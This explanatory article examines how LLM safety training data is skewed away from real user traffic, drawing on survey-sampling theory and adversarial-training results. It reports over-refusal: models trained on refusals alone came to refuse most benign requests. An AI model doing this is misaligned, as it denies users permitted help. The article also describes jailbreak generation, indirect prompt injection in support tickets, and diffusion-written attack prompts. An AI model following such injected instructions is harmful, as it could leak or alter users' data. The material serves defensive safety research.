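# Representativeness and AI training data deliberately skewed toward safety

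## How safety training data differs from what users send

Developers turn a large language model into an assistant by training it on requests paired with good answers. Some of these examples, called safety data, teach the model to handle requests that are harmful, are meant to trick it, or merely look dangerous. Safety data is full of requests for poisons, disguised attacks and innocent questions that contain the word "kill", so it does not resemble ordinary use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that people mostly use chat assistants for advice and information.

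Developers deliberately make safety data differ from a model's deployment distribution, which is the relative frequency of the requests the model receives in real use. But good data is usually expected to represent the people or situations it will serve, and European law requires this for some AI systems. How badly these two aims conflict depends partly on the size of the difference, which is surprisingly hard to measure.

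### Where safety data enters training

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. For its open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA used 25 trillion tokens, and switched to mainly high-quality sources such as Wikipedia for the last 6% of the run. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but does not reliably decline requests. Developers have mostly added safety examples in later stages, though *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds them before fine-tuning begins.

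In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with answers, raising the probability of each answer token by token. People can write the answers, but in recent open recipes other models write most of them. Developers add much of the safety data at this stage, pairing harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with helpful replies.

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning come next. In preference tuning, each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and training shifts probability from the worse to the better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers differ in how much safety training they include at these stages. The Olmo team used safety prompts in preference tuning, but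 its reinforcement-learning prompts cover only mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA built 21 reinforcement-learning environments and added two for safety, one to reduce needless refusals and one to harden the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules.

### What the examples look like

The following invented examples show the range of safety training data. In a plain refusal, a user asks how to read an ex-girlfriend's messages without her noticing, and the training answer declines and gives the reason in one sentence. A borderline prompt is harmless but resembles a harmful one, such as "Which cleaning products must I never mix?" The training answer names the products, because people who don't know are the ones at risk. An adversarial prompt disguises a harmful request. For example,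 a user asks for a thriller chapter in which a detective puts spyware on a phone, with every step correct because "my readers are experts". The training answer writes the scene but leaves out the working steps. A synthetic edge case is one that developers have a model invent because real logs hardly contain it, such as a horse vet asking, half in Portuguese and half in English, what dose of a sedative would kill a mare.

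Real datasets combine several kinds of prompts. The training set in *WildGuard* (2024), a project on moderation tools whose data the Olmo team reused, has 86,759 items: 48,783 single prompts and 37,976 prompts with responses. It includes direct and adversarial prompts, both harmful and benign, drawn from model-generated text, real conversations and older collections by human annotators. NVIDIA's data for *Nemotron 3 Super* covers a wider range, including prompts that provoke needless refusals, demographic bias or the copying of copyrighted text. Depending on the case, the model is trained to offer a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the benign part of a request and ignore the rest.

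The harmless examples help keep a model from refusing benign requests. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports that, of five models trained on refusals alone, three were refusing more than 80% of benign requests within ten training steps and the other two within thirty.

### Two errors and how to count them

A safety-trained model can fail by giving harmful answers or by refusing requests it should have answered. Attack success rate measures the first failure as the share of harmful or adversarial test prompts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is better. The second failure is called over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) describes as refusing "even when a safe and plausible answer is possible". A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so neither measure means much without the other.

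*XSTest* (2023), one of two over-refusal benchmarks that recur in the literature, pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe counterparts. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on content moderation, gives "kill a process" as an example of such a safe prompt. The *XSTest* prompts are short, single-turn English questions, and the paper warns that failing the benchmark exposes a weakness but passing it does not establish a general strength.

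*OR-Bench* uses an automated pipeline to generate large numbers of prompts that provoke over-refusal. One of its borderline examples is a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

### Safety data in published recipes

The share of safety data in a training mix is its mixing ratio. The Allen Institute gives the clearest counts, listing its prompts by source in *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3*. NVIDIA gives approximate counts by domain for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model with an emphasis on mathematics and programming. The totals below add up the rows labeled as safety data.

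| Recipe | Date | Stage | Safety examples | All examples | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | Nov 2024 | Fine-tuning | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| *Tulu 3* | Nov 2024 | Preference tuning | 63,695 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
| *Olmo 3* Instruct | Dec 2025 | Fine-tuning | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| *Olmo 3* Instruct | Dec 2025 | Preference tuning | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
| *Olmo 3* Think 7B | Dec 2025 | Fine-tuning | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
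| *Olmo 3* Think | Dec 2025 | Preference tuning | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Mar 2026 | Fine-tuning | about 4,000 | about 26.6 million | 0.015% |

For fine-tuning, *Tulu 3* and the Instruct version of *Olmo 3* used almost the same number of safety prompts, about 110,000, from the same three collections. Those prompts' share of the data more than halved in *Olmo 3* because the rest of the data grew, including tool use, logic puzzles and real chat. The share of safety data can therefore fall without anyone deciding to train less on safety.

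The NVIDIA figure is hundreds of times smaller, so not every recipe is heavy in safety data, at least by count. Other companies' models, which had their own safety training, wrote many of the NVIDIA model's training answers. The model may have learned some caution from those answers, but that is a guess.

Safety examples can make up a much larger share of the data in a dedicated safety stage. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian Portuguese model, had a separate round of fine-tuning with 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with benign requests. These safety examples made up 40% to 90% of that round, depending on how much general data was mixed in. Their share of all the training data would be tiny, so any quoted ratio needs to include the training stage it applies to.

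### Harmful requests in real traffic

Figures for user traffic come from logged conversations and software that flags toxic text. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) has a million conversations from a public demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 54,427 of them, or 5.4%. It flagged 33,968 for sexual content, 21,167 for harassment, 9,499 for violence, 3,591 for hate and 863 for self-harm, with some conversations in several categories. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe the models and use adversarial and explicit prompts early, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower.

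*WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT logs, has a higher rate of toxic text than *LMSYS-Chat-1M* and four other datasets when the same moderation tool is used on all of them. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations with five commercial assistants that users made public by sharing a link. Depending on the detector, 6.8% or 9.7% of these conversations contain toxic text from the user. The mean toxicity score was 0.0407 for Claude conversations and 0.0088 for Perplexity conversations. People choose which conversations to share, so these numbers may reflect what users find worth showing as much as what they usually ask. Still, there is evidently no single deployment distribution for chatbots.

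### Why the two shares are hard to compare

The Allen Institute's mixes contain 4% to 15% safety data, and the traffic samples with a published rate contain roughly 5% to 10% toxic conversations. The similarity between these ranges doesn't show that the skew is small, because they measure different things.

The recipe figures count every prompt from a safety collection, including the harmless ones, while the traffic figures count what a classifier flags. The two methods give very different results on the same data. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 2.6% of the Tulu mix as unsafe, whereas adding up the labels gives 11.8%. Much of the gap presumably consists of borderline prompts and refusals, which a classifier shouldn't flag. Some of what it does flag is harmless, such as an ordinary answer to a medical question. Measured by classifier, the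 training mix appears to contain a smaller share of unsafe material than the traffic.

Toxicity also differs from harmfulness. A toxicity detector counts an insult aimed at the chatbot, which may need no refusal, but can miss a polite question about growing a dangerous pathogen because it contains no toxic words. Developers had requests like the pathogen question in mind when they wrote their safety data.

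Then there is the unit. Traffic studies count conversations and recipes count examples, but a model's behaviour depends on how much each example weighs in training. NVIDIA repeats small datasets many times and large ones only a few times when it trains *Nemotron 3 Nano*, so a small safety set weighs more than its count suggests. Length can pull the other way. In the first phase of fine-tuning for *Nemotron 3 Super*, the training objective is an average over all output tokens,

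$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{t \in O_c} \ell_t}{\sum_{c} |O_c|},$$

where $O_c$ is the set of output tokens in conversation $c$ and $\ell_t$ is the penalty for giving token $t$ a low probability. A refusal of 50 tokens then has a hundredth of the weight of a proof of 5,000. In the second phase NVIDIA averages within each conversation first, and the two count equally. The same examples thus have two quite different effective mixing ratios within one recipe.

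Safety data differs from harmful traffic more clearly in content than in amount, since the published numbers do not establish that it far outweighs that traffic. Well over half of the flagged conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* involve sexual content, whereas developers build safety sets to cover many kinds of harm and fill them with attacks and near-misses they create themselves.

### Why developers skew the data

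Hardly any part of a training mix matches real use, because developers choose data for what it teaches. In *Tulu 3*, over a third of the fine-tuning prompts are mathematics, and safety prompts outnumber the 100,000 real user prompts from *WildChat*. Developers have some further reasons for choosing safety data that differs from real use.

Harmful requests are rare, so sampling training data in proportion to real use leaves too few examples of each kind for a model to learn from. At the rate in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 86 that the moderation tool flags for self-harm. The model would have to learn from those 86 how to distinguish a novelist writing about self-harm from a teenager in danger, in every language it supports.

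Errors also differ greatly in how much harm they do. A model that mishandled all 863 of the self-harm conversations in that collection, and nothing else, would still have an average accuracy above 99.9%. Someone who thinks one such failure is worse than a thousand clumsy answers about pasta will want the training data to give self-harm conversations more weight than their frequency alone would.

Finally, attackers adapt. Training a model to answer ordinary questions doesn't much change which questions people ask, but when a jailbreak stops working, attackers have a reason to look for another. Last year's logs are therefore a poor guide to new attacks. NVIDIA tries to anticipate these attacks by generating its own. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, it took jailbreak prompts from the fine-tuning data, rewrote them repeatedly against an early version of the model, and kept those with a high success rate.

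*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar approach to indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides a malicious instruction in a document the model opens during a harmless task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a support ticket that contains a hidden instruction to alter or leak data. An attacking model rewrites the instruction until a defending model follows it, and only successful attacks enter the dataset. Every ticket in the dataset therefore contains an attack that has worked at least once, unlike the tickets in a company's actual support queue.

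## What "representative" means, and which meanings skewed data can satisfy

A collection of support tickets that all hide working attacks looks nothing like a company's real queue, but the word "representative" is loose enough that someone could still call the collection representative of attacks. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the word's uses in 1979 and 1980, and later papers differ on how many meanings they found. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) reports nine, while *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six.

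Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, extended the catalogue of meanings to machine learning. They treat "representative" as a suitcase word, one with several meanings, so people can agree on the word while meaning different things by it. Five of its meanings are relevant to safety data: general acclaim, a miniature of the population, the absence of selective forces, the typical case, and coverage.

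### Five meanings applied to safety data

General acclaim means calling data representative as praise, without evidence. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the documentation of a dataset of questions about time, which calls the data "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" without argument. They found such claims in 10 of 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. Any dataset can satisfy this meaning, including one skewed toward safety.

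A dataset is proportionally representative if it is a miniature of the population, with each kind of case making up the same share of the data as of the world. Safety data is deliberately skewed, so it isn't representative in this sense. Even among harmful requests alone, the mix of harms differs from that in the world. But no dataset is a perfect miniature, because, as Chasalow and Levy explain, it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables. A developer who wanted a miniature would still have to choose which features to match.

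The absence of selective forces concerns how cases got into the sample. Schouten and colleagues define it exactly for surveys. Let $\rho_i$ be the probability that person $i$ responds when asked. The responses are representative in the strong sense if $\rho_i$ is the same for everyone and people respond independently of each other. They are representative in a weaker sense, with respect to one variable such as age, if the average $\rho$ is the same in every age group. If we replace people with conversations, and responding with inclusion in the dataset, safety data meets neither definition. For example, NVIDIA deliberately applied a selective force when it kept only the jailbreaks that often worked.

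Safety data can more easily be representative in the sense of being a collection of typical cases, because a developer can write one clear example of each known trick. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest measuring how typical an example is by its average distance from the other members of its group. Borderline prompts, such as harmless requests that mention killing something, don't fit this meaning because developers choose them for being unusual.

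"Typical" can also easily come to mean "ideal". Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They chose Muncie even though they admitted that its small Black and immigrant population was unusual, and then left Black residents out of the results. A safety team may likewise treat an attacker who is easy to imagine as typical, such as one who writes fluent English and asks about bombs.

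That leaves coverage, which developers of safety data mostly aim for. In the minimal version that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe, the sample contains at least one case from each relevant part of the population, and the proportions don't matter. One case is too few to train on, so coverage in safety data has to mean having enough cases of each important kind for a model to learn from or a tester to use. Synthetic data can help because developers can generate rare kinds of cases as needed.

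Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose measuring coverage by entropy. If a share $s_i$ of the sample belongs to kind $i$, the score is

$$C = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \log s_i ,$$

which is highest when all $k$ kinds are equally common. With natural logarithms, a sample split evenly between harmful and other requests scores 0.69, the maximum for two kinds. A sample with 0.1% harmful requests scores 0.008. But the even sample would also score 0.69 if its harmful half were a single question about spyware, reworded hundreds of times. The measure is only as good as the list of kinds, and somebody has to write that list.

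Researchers outside safety work also aim for coverage. Of the 108 NeurIPS papers, 66 described their data in terms of coverage and 15 in terms of a miniature, and some used both. Chasalow and Levy also cite researchers who use "user-representative" for test sets with equal numbers from every subgroup of users, which are usually not proportional. "Representation bias" also has two meanings. It can mean that a group's share of the data is wrong, or that its share is right but too small for the model to learn the group well, in which case adding examples of the group makes its share wrong.

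### From Kiaer's miniature to Neyman's method

The miniature meaning came first. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that governments could survey part of a population instead of counting everyone. One critic called the idea "dangerous". Kiaer promised an "approximate miniature" of the country and compared it to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. He argued that if samples from both barrels agree wherever we can check, we can study the small barrel to draw conclusions about the large one.

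*Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) separates two ideas in Kiaer's proposal. A good sample should look like the population, and it should come from a procedure that leaves no room for personal preference. Kiaer tried both, picking people by the first letter of their surnames in one survey and using census figures to choose districts in another. The two ideas can conflict, because a fair procedure sometimes produces a lopsided sample. In 1926 a report for the Institute recommended random selection and deliberate matching on equal terms.

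The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman ended that truce with *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), which examined a case in which matching had gone badly. The Italian government was about to destroy the original sheets of its 1921 census, and the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to choose a sample to keep. They chose 29 of 214 districts so that the sample's averages for seven characteristics would match the national ones. Those averages did match, but the averages of other characteristics often didn't, and the spread of values matched worse still, even for the original seven. A dataset built to match user logs on topic and language is likely to have similar problems with unmatched features, such as the user's intent.

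Gini and Galvani came to doubt that "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning. Neyman's answer was to define a representative *method*. Suppose someone wants to know a quantity $X$ of a population, such as average income, and computes from each possible sample $\Sigma$ a lower limit $X_1(\Sigma)$ and an upper limit $X_2(\Sigma)$. The method of sampling is representative if it allows limits for which

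$$\Pr\big(X_1(\Sigma) \le X \le X_2(\Sigma)\big) \ge \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a level of confidence fixed in advance, say 99%, and the guarantee holds whatever the unknown properties of the population. The definition doesn't require the sample to look like anything.

This permits a good deal of skew. In stratified sampling, the sampler divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Earlier theory assumed that the number drawn from each stratum was proportional to its size. Neyman dropped that restriction and showed that proportional draws are generally not the most precise. For a fixed total sample size, the error is smallest when the number drawn from stratum $i$ is proportional to $M_i S_i$, where $M_i$ is the size of the stratum and $S_i$ measures how much its members vary. In a survey of Polish workers, it made sense to sample more heavily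 where workers were numerous and their numbers varied.

Neyman added the condition that the sampler must know in advance which question the sample will answer. This matters for models with many uses, because a skew that suits one question can make the answer to another less precise than proportional sampling would. For a sample with unforeseen uses, like the Italian one, Neyman thought proportional sampling was the best one could do.

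### Recovering a rate of 0.1% from a sample that is half harmful

Suppose a company has logs of 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. It randomly draws 500 of the harmful ones and 500 of the other 999,000. Half of the sample is harmful, which is 500 times the true share.

Each harmful conversation had a selection probability of 500/1,000, or 0.5. Each of the others had a probability of 500/999,000, or about 0.0005. The remedy, which de Waal and Scholtus (2023) trace to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, is to weight each case by the inverse of its selection probability. A harmful conversation then stands for 2 conversations and each of the others for 1,998. If $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the selection probability, the estimated harmful share is

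$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i} = \frac{500 \times 2}{500 \times 2 + 500 \times 1{,}998} = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.1\%.$$

This is slightly circular, since the company had to know the number of harmful conversations to set up the draw, but the weights also help it estimate things it didn't know. Suppose reviewers find that the model mishandled 100 of the 500 harmful conversations and 5 of the 500 others. The raw failure rate is 10.5%, which reflects the skewed mix of the sample. The weighted rate, which estimates failures across all conversations, is $(100 \times 2 + 5 \times 1{,}998)/1{,}000{,}000$, or about 1.0%. The company also learns that the model fails on roughly a fifth of harmful requests. A plain random sample of 1,000 would have contained one harmful conversation on average, with about a 37% chance of containing none.

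So a half-harmful sample can come from a representative method in Neyman's sense. Whether it's a good design depends on the question. If the company only wants the overall failure rate, and the rates above are about right, Neyman's formula puts 4 harmful conversations in a sample of 1,000. If the company instead wants to estimate the average damage per conversation, and counts each failure on a harmful request as a thousand times worse than an ordinary one, the same formula gives about 800. The case for a heavy skew therefore depends on a judgement about how bad the failures are, or on wanting a separate figure for harmful requests, neither of which can be derived from the statistics.

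### Where safety data differs from a survey sample

Most skewed safety data can't be called representative in the modern sense, because nobody knows its selection probabilities. Red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, don't draw their prompts at random from a list of all possible attacks, and neither does a model that generates synthetic prompts from a developer's instructions. There is no $\pi_i$ to invert, and Neyman himself wrote that without random variation or random sampling there is "no room for probabilities". Prompts that a developer samples from real logs are an exception, provided the developer records how it drew them.

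Researchers in other fields have worked around missing probabilities by estimating the weights. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) describes the UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 volunteers. Only 5.5% of the people it invited took part, and they were healthier and better educated than the British population. Other researchers compared the volunteers with a representative sample of the people the study was meant to reflect and computed weights from the differences. Nearly all the associations they checked were biased, and some reversed direction after weighting.

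A developer could do something similar by comparing its safety data with a random sample of real traffic. This fits the view Zhao defends against Neyman's, that a representative sample is one with a balanced composition, however it was drawn. But the developer would have to know which features of a request matter. Weights also can only adjust cases already in the data, so they can't make up for a kind of request if no red-teamer wrote anything like it.

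Size does not make a dataset representative either. Chiolero cites a survey of American Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week, which overestimated the uptake of Covid-19 vaccines by 17 percentage points. A carefully run panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure. The roughly 100,000 safety prompts in *Tulu 3* may be enough for training, but their number is not evidence that they reflect what users ask.

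Another objection is that the strata depend on software that makes mistakes, but this is less serious than it sounds, at least for estimates. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the 1,000 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 10,790 conversations, only 800 of them harmful. A company that counted every flagged conversation as harmful would put the harmful share at about 1.1%, more than ten times the true share. If it instead draws 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations and has people label them correctly, the weighted estimate is still right on average, because the company knows the selection probabilities even though some conversations are in the wrong stratum.

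The estimate becomes less precise. The unflagged stratum holds 200 harmful conversations among some 989,000. About nine samples in ten will contain no harmful conversations and give an estimate near 0.08%, while most of the rest will contain exactly one and give nearly 0.28%. Neyman saw the same danger in leaving out districts with few workers, even though it looked sensible. Together, those districts might hold as many workers as the industrial districts, with quite different family lives. The harmful requests that a classifier misses probably also differ from those it catches, perhaps by being more polite.

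The main difference is that survey theory is for estimating a quantity, while training changes how a model behaves. A statistician can draw a skewed sample and then weight the data to correct the estimate. Training has no separate correction step, and applying the same weights during training (importance weighting) would give the 500 harmful examples 0.1% of the total weight, undoing the skew the developer wanted.

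Neyman did allow, however, that deliberate selection can work well when the aim is to learn how one variable depends on another. For example, an engineer who wants to know how far a spring stretches under different loads will test light and heavy loads, regardless of which loads it usually carries. Neyman thought such cases "rather exceptional" in survey work, but they are normal in machine learning, because a model has to learn how the right answer depends on the request.

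The comparison holds as long as the request alone determines the right answer, but some requests don't. Someone who asks how to open a locked car may be its owner or a thief. A sensible policy depends partly on what share of the people who ask are thieves, and skewed data gets such frequencies wrong.

### Whether science needs representative samples

Epidemiologists have had much the same argument. In 2013 Kenneth Rothman and two colleagues published the paper *Why Representativeness Should Be Avoided*. Chasalow and Levy quote one contributor to the dispute who accepted representativeness for opinion polls and public health but called it "not a reasonable aim for a scientific study" of how nature works. Others argued that descriptive research is science too.

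Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, think the two sides had different purposes in mind. They imagine a cause whose effect is stronger when two other factors, both rare in the population, are present. A proportional sample gives the right average effect for that population, but contains too few unusual cases to show how the effect changes. A sample skewed so that the rare factors are common shows how the effect changes but gives the wrong average. They conclude that the skewed sample is always preferable if the researcher also knows how common the factors really are, because it can then serve both purposes.

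Safety training is mostly on Rothman's side of this distinction, because a developer wants the model to learn how a good answer changes when a request turns from innocent to dangerous. A claim that the model wrongly refuses 2% of its users is on the other side, because it describes a population. Developers should want the combination that Sikorski and colleagues favour, skewed data plus knowledge of the real frequencies, but the public traffic samples give only a rough idea of those frequencies.

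In the UK Biobank, though, selection distorted relationships between variables as well as averages. Chiolero therefore calls the division between describing and explaining debatable, and recommends asking whether a finding applies to a stated target population. To answer that, researchers need to know which factors change the result and how common those factors are in the sample and in the target population.

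Chasalow and Levy conclude from their history that "representative" can "rarely stand alone". Kruskal and Mosteller had similarly advised using the word only with an account of how the sample was obtained. For safety data, a useful claim would also name the population and the purpose. The phrase "representative of real-world risks" is only general acclaim for the data. An outsider with access to the data could check a claim about coverage, such as "at least 200 examples of every harm in our usage policy, in each of the ten languages we support".

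## Choosing the distribution that safety data should match

A target distribution is the distribution that a developer wants a dataset to match or serve. A developer who promises at least 200 examples for every harm in a usage policy has implicitly chosen one. The developer could instead have aimed for last month's requests, or for the requests that would do the most damage if the model mishandled them. These targets produce very different datasets, and a developer can't choose between them on statistical grounds alone.

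A hypothetical chatbot receives a million requests of four types. Everyday requests for things like recipes and code make up 990,000 of them, and 9,000 are borderline prompts, such as questions about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Another 990 ask how to put spyware on a partner's phone, and 10 ask for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The table shows each type's share of the data under five possible targets. All the numbers are invented.

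| Request type | Recent traffic | Traffic weighted by severity | Harmful outputs only | Worst group | Hazard list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 99.0% | 32.2% | 10% | 0% | 59.4% |
| Borderline | 0.9% | 2.9% | 10% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Spyware | 0.099% | 32.2% | 79% | 0% | 20.1% |
| Pathogen | 0.001% | 32.6% | 1% | 0% | 20.0% |

### Recent traffic

The most obvious target is the deployment distribution, which a developer can estimate from recent logs. If $n_i$ of $N$ logged requests are of type $i$, that type has the share $p_i = n_i/N$. The developer needs logs it may lawfully use and a way to sort the requests into types.

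Under this target, as in any proportional sample, the rarest requests would be almost absent. The developer would need a sample of about 300,000 to have less than a 5% chance of missing pathogen requests entirely, and even that sample would typically contain only three. Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to rare failures in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Traffic also changes. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three small models on *WildChat* prompts from one period, group of users or region. They then tested each on prompts from another, comparing it with a model whose training data included that other period, group or region. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the mismatched models lost 73% of them on average. A model trained on the first four months of data lost 53% of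 comparisons on prompts from a few months later and tied 15%. The prompts were all in English and GPT-4o judged general quality, so the size of the effect on safety is unknown. But logs from one region are evidently a poor guide to what people ask in another.

### Traffic weighted by severity

A developer who worries more about some failures than others can multiply each type's frequency by the harm $c_i$ that one mishandled request would do:

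$$w_i = \frac{p_i c_i}{\sum_j p_j c_j}.$$

Multiplying $p_i$ by $c_i$ is useful because a model that fails less on the weighted data also does less expected harm. If the model mishandles a fraction $f_i$ of requests of type $i$, the expected harm per request is $\sum_i p_i c_i f_i$. The average failure rate on the weighted data is $\sum_i w_i f_i$, which is the same sum divided by a constant.

Suppose the harm is 1 for an everyday request, 10 for a borderline one, 1,000 for spyware and 100,000 for a pathogen. Everyday, spyware and pathogen requests then each get about a third of the data. If the harm of a pathogen request is a million instead, the pathogen share rises from 33% to 83%. The weight on pathogen requests, the most important number in the mix, is a guess at their frequency multiplied by a guess at their harm. Nobody knows the harm to within a factor of ten, and estimates of the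 frequency are hardly better.

Published severity scales don't help much. *HALF* (2025), a method for evaluating fairness, weights severe, moderate and mild domains 3:2:1. If the chatbot's developer used those weights, counting pathogens as severe, spyware as moderate and the rest as mild, pathogen requests would make up 0.003% of the data, barely more than in the raw traffic. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines severity and likelihood into four levels, from negligible to high, and uses them to grade answers. Levels like these only rank harms, so they don't provide the ratios the formula requires.

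Severity also varies from user to user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates how likely an answer is to harm a particular person, and one of its examples is advising someone with no income to take on major debt. The same advice might suit a surgeon, but a single $c_i$ for all questions about debt averages over both users.

### Natural language restricted to harmful outputs

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, start from what the model must not write. Let $q(x,y)$ be the distribution of prompts $x$ and responses $y$ in natural language, and let $h(y)=1$ if a response is harmful. Their target is

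$$q(x,y \mid h(y)=1) = \begin{cases} q(x,y)/Z & \text{for harmful } y, \\ 0 & \text{for harmless } y, \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of a harmful response. In other words, they drop every pair with a harmless response and rescale the rest. Suppose that, in natural text, a harmful response follows 100 of the everyday requests, 100 of the borderline ones, 790 of the spyware requests and all 10 of the pathogen requests. Spyware then makes up 79% of the target and pathogens 1%. The harmless bulk is gone, but a rare catastrophe is still rare, because the formula keeps the relative frequencies of harmful responses and takes no account of how harmful they are.

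Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so a developer needs a supply of harmful responses and a way to work backwards to the prompts that would naturally lead to them.

### Distributional adversarial training

Adversarial training, which Hu and colleagues build on, trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Its loss, a number measuring how badly the model does on an example, is the worst one within reach:

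$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(x,y;\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\delta$ is a change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The ideal is a low average of this loss over all the harmful cases in natural language. Hu and colleagues distinguish two ways of falling short. The training prompts may fail to cover the distribution, or the search may fail to find the worst $\delta$ for each prompt. They argue that earlier work concentrated on the search, so that a model may withstand an elaborate attack and then give way when someone rewords or translates the request.

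To improve coverage, the team used a diffusion language model. Ordinary language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in a missing prompt for a given response. For each harmful behaviour in the training part of HarmBench, a public collection of such behaviours, the diffusion model generated 1,000 prompts. The team kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect, which gave 1,600 prompts in total. They then trained that model away from the harmful response and towards a refusal under the worst $\delta$ the search could find, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour on ordinary conversations.

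They also prove a bound. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the average robust loss over the true harm-restricted distribution, and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the average when the diffusion model supplies the prompts. Assume that the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Assume also that, averaged over harmful responses, the total variation distance between the true prompts and the generated ones is at most $\varepsilon$. (This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts.) Then

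$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - \mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

For a single response, replacing one prompt distribution with another at distance $d$ changes the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2Md$. Averaging this bound over responses proves the result. With $M=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks differ by at most 0.2.

The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about $\varepsilon$. Hu and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$, which would require knowing $q$. The theorem also assumes that harmful responses are drawn as often as they occur in natural language, whereas the experiments take them from HarmBench's list. Keeping only the best 16 prompts in 1,000 moves the data further from the theorem's distribution. The actual training data is closer to a hazard list with natural-sounding prompts.

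The team tested two models on 100 harmful behaviours from another benchmark, using five kinds of attack. The table compares their method with two earlier forms of adversarial training. In the "any attack" column, a behaviour counts as broken if at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | Training | Attack success rate, any attack | Attack success rate, diffusion-written prompts | *XSTest* compliance | MMLU (general knowledge) |
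|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 100% | 98% | 0.660 | 0.638 |
| Llama 3 8B | Continuous adversarial | 88% | 88% | 0.464 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 77% | 77% | 0.456 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3 8B | Distributional | 36% | 32% | 0.464 | 0.639 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 100% | 99% | 0.748 | 0.789 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Continuous adversarial | 93% | 92% | 0.544 | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 75% | 75% | 0.388 | 0.778 |
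| Qwen2.5 14B | Distributional | 18% | 14% | 0.464 | 0.773 |

The improvement is large, but nearly all of it comes from one attack, which uses prompts written by the same technique that produced the training data. Because the prompts are so similar to the training data, this test overstates how well the method works. On Llama, the other four attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time with the new method and at most 13% with continuous adversarial training.

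Two further experiments on Llama are better evidence that the choice of prompts matters. Going from 1 to 16 generated prompts per behaviour cut the success rate of the diffusion attack from 54% to 22%. The model resisted 78% of attacks when trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, but only 39% when trained on the 16 least effective, with equal compliance with benign requests. Coverage alone wasn't enough, though. Without the search for the worst $\delta$, the success rate on diffusion-written prompts fell to 23%, but at least one attack still succeeded for 88% of behaviours.

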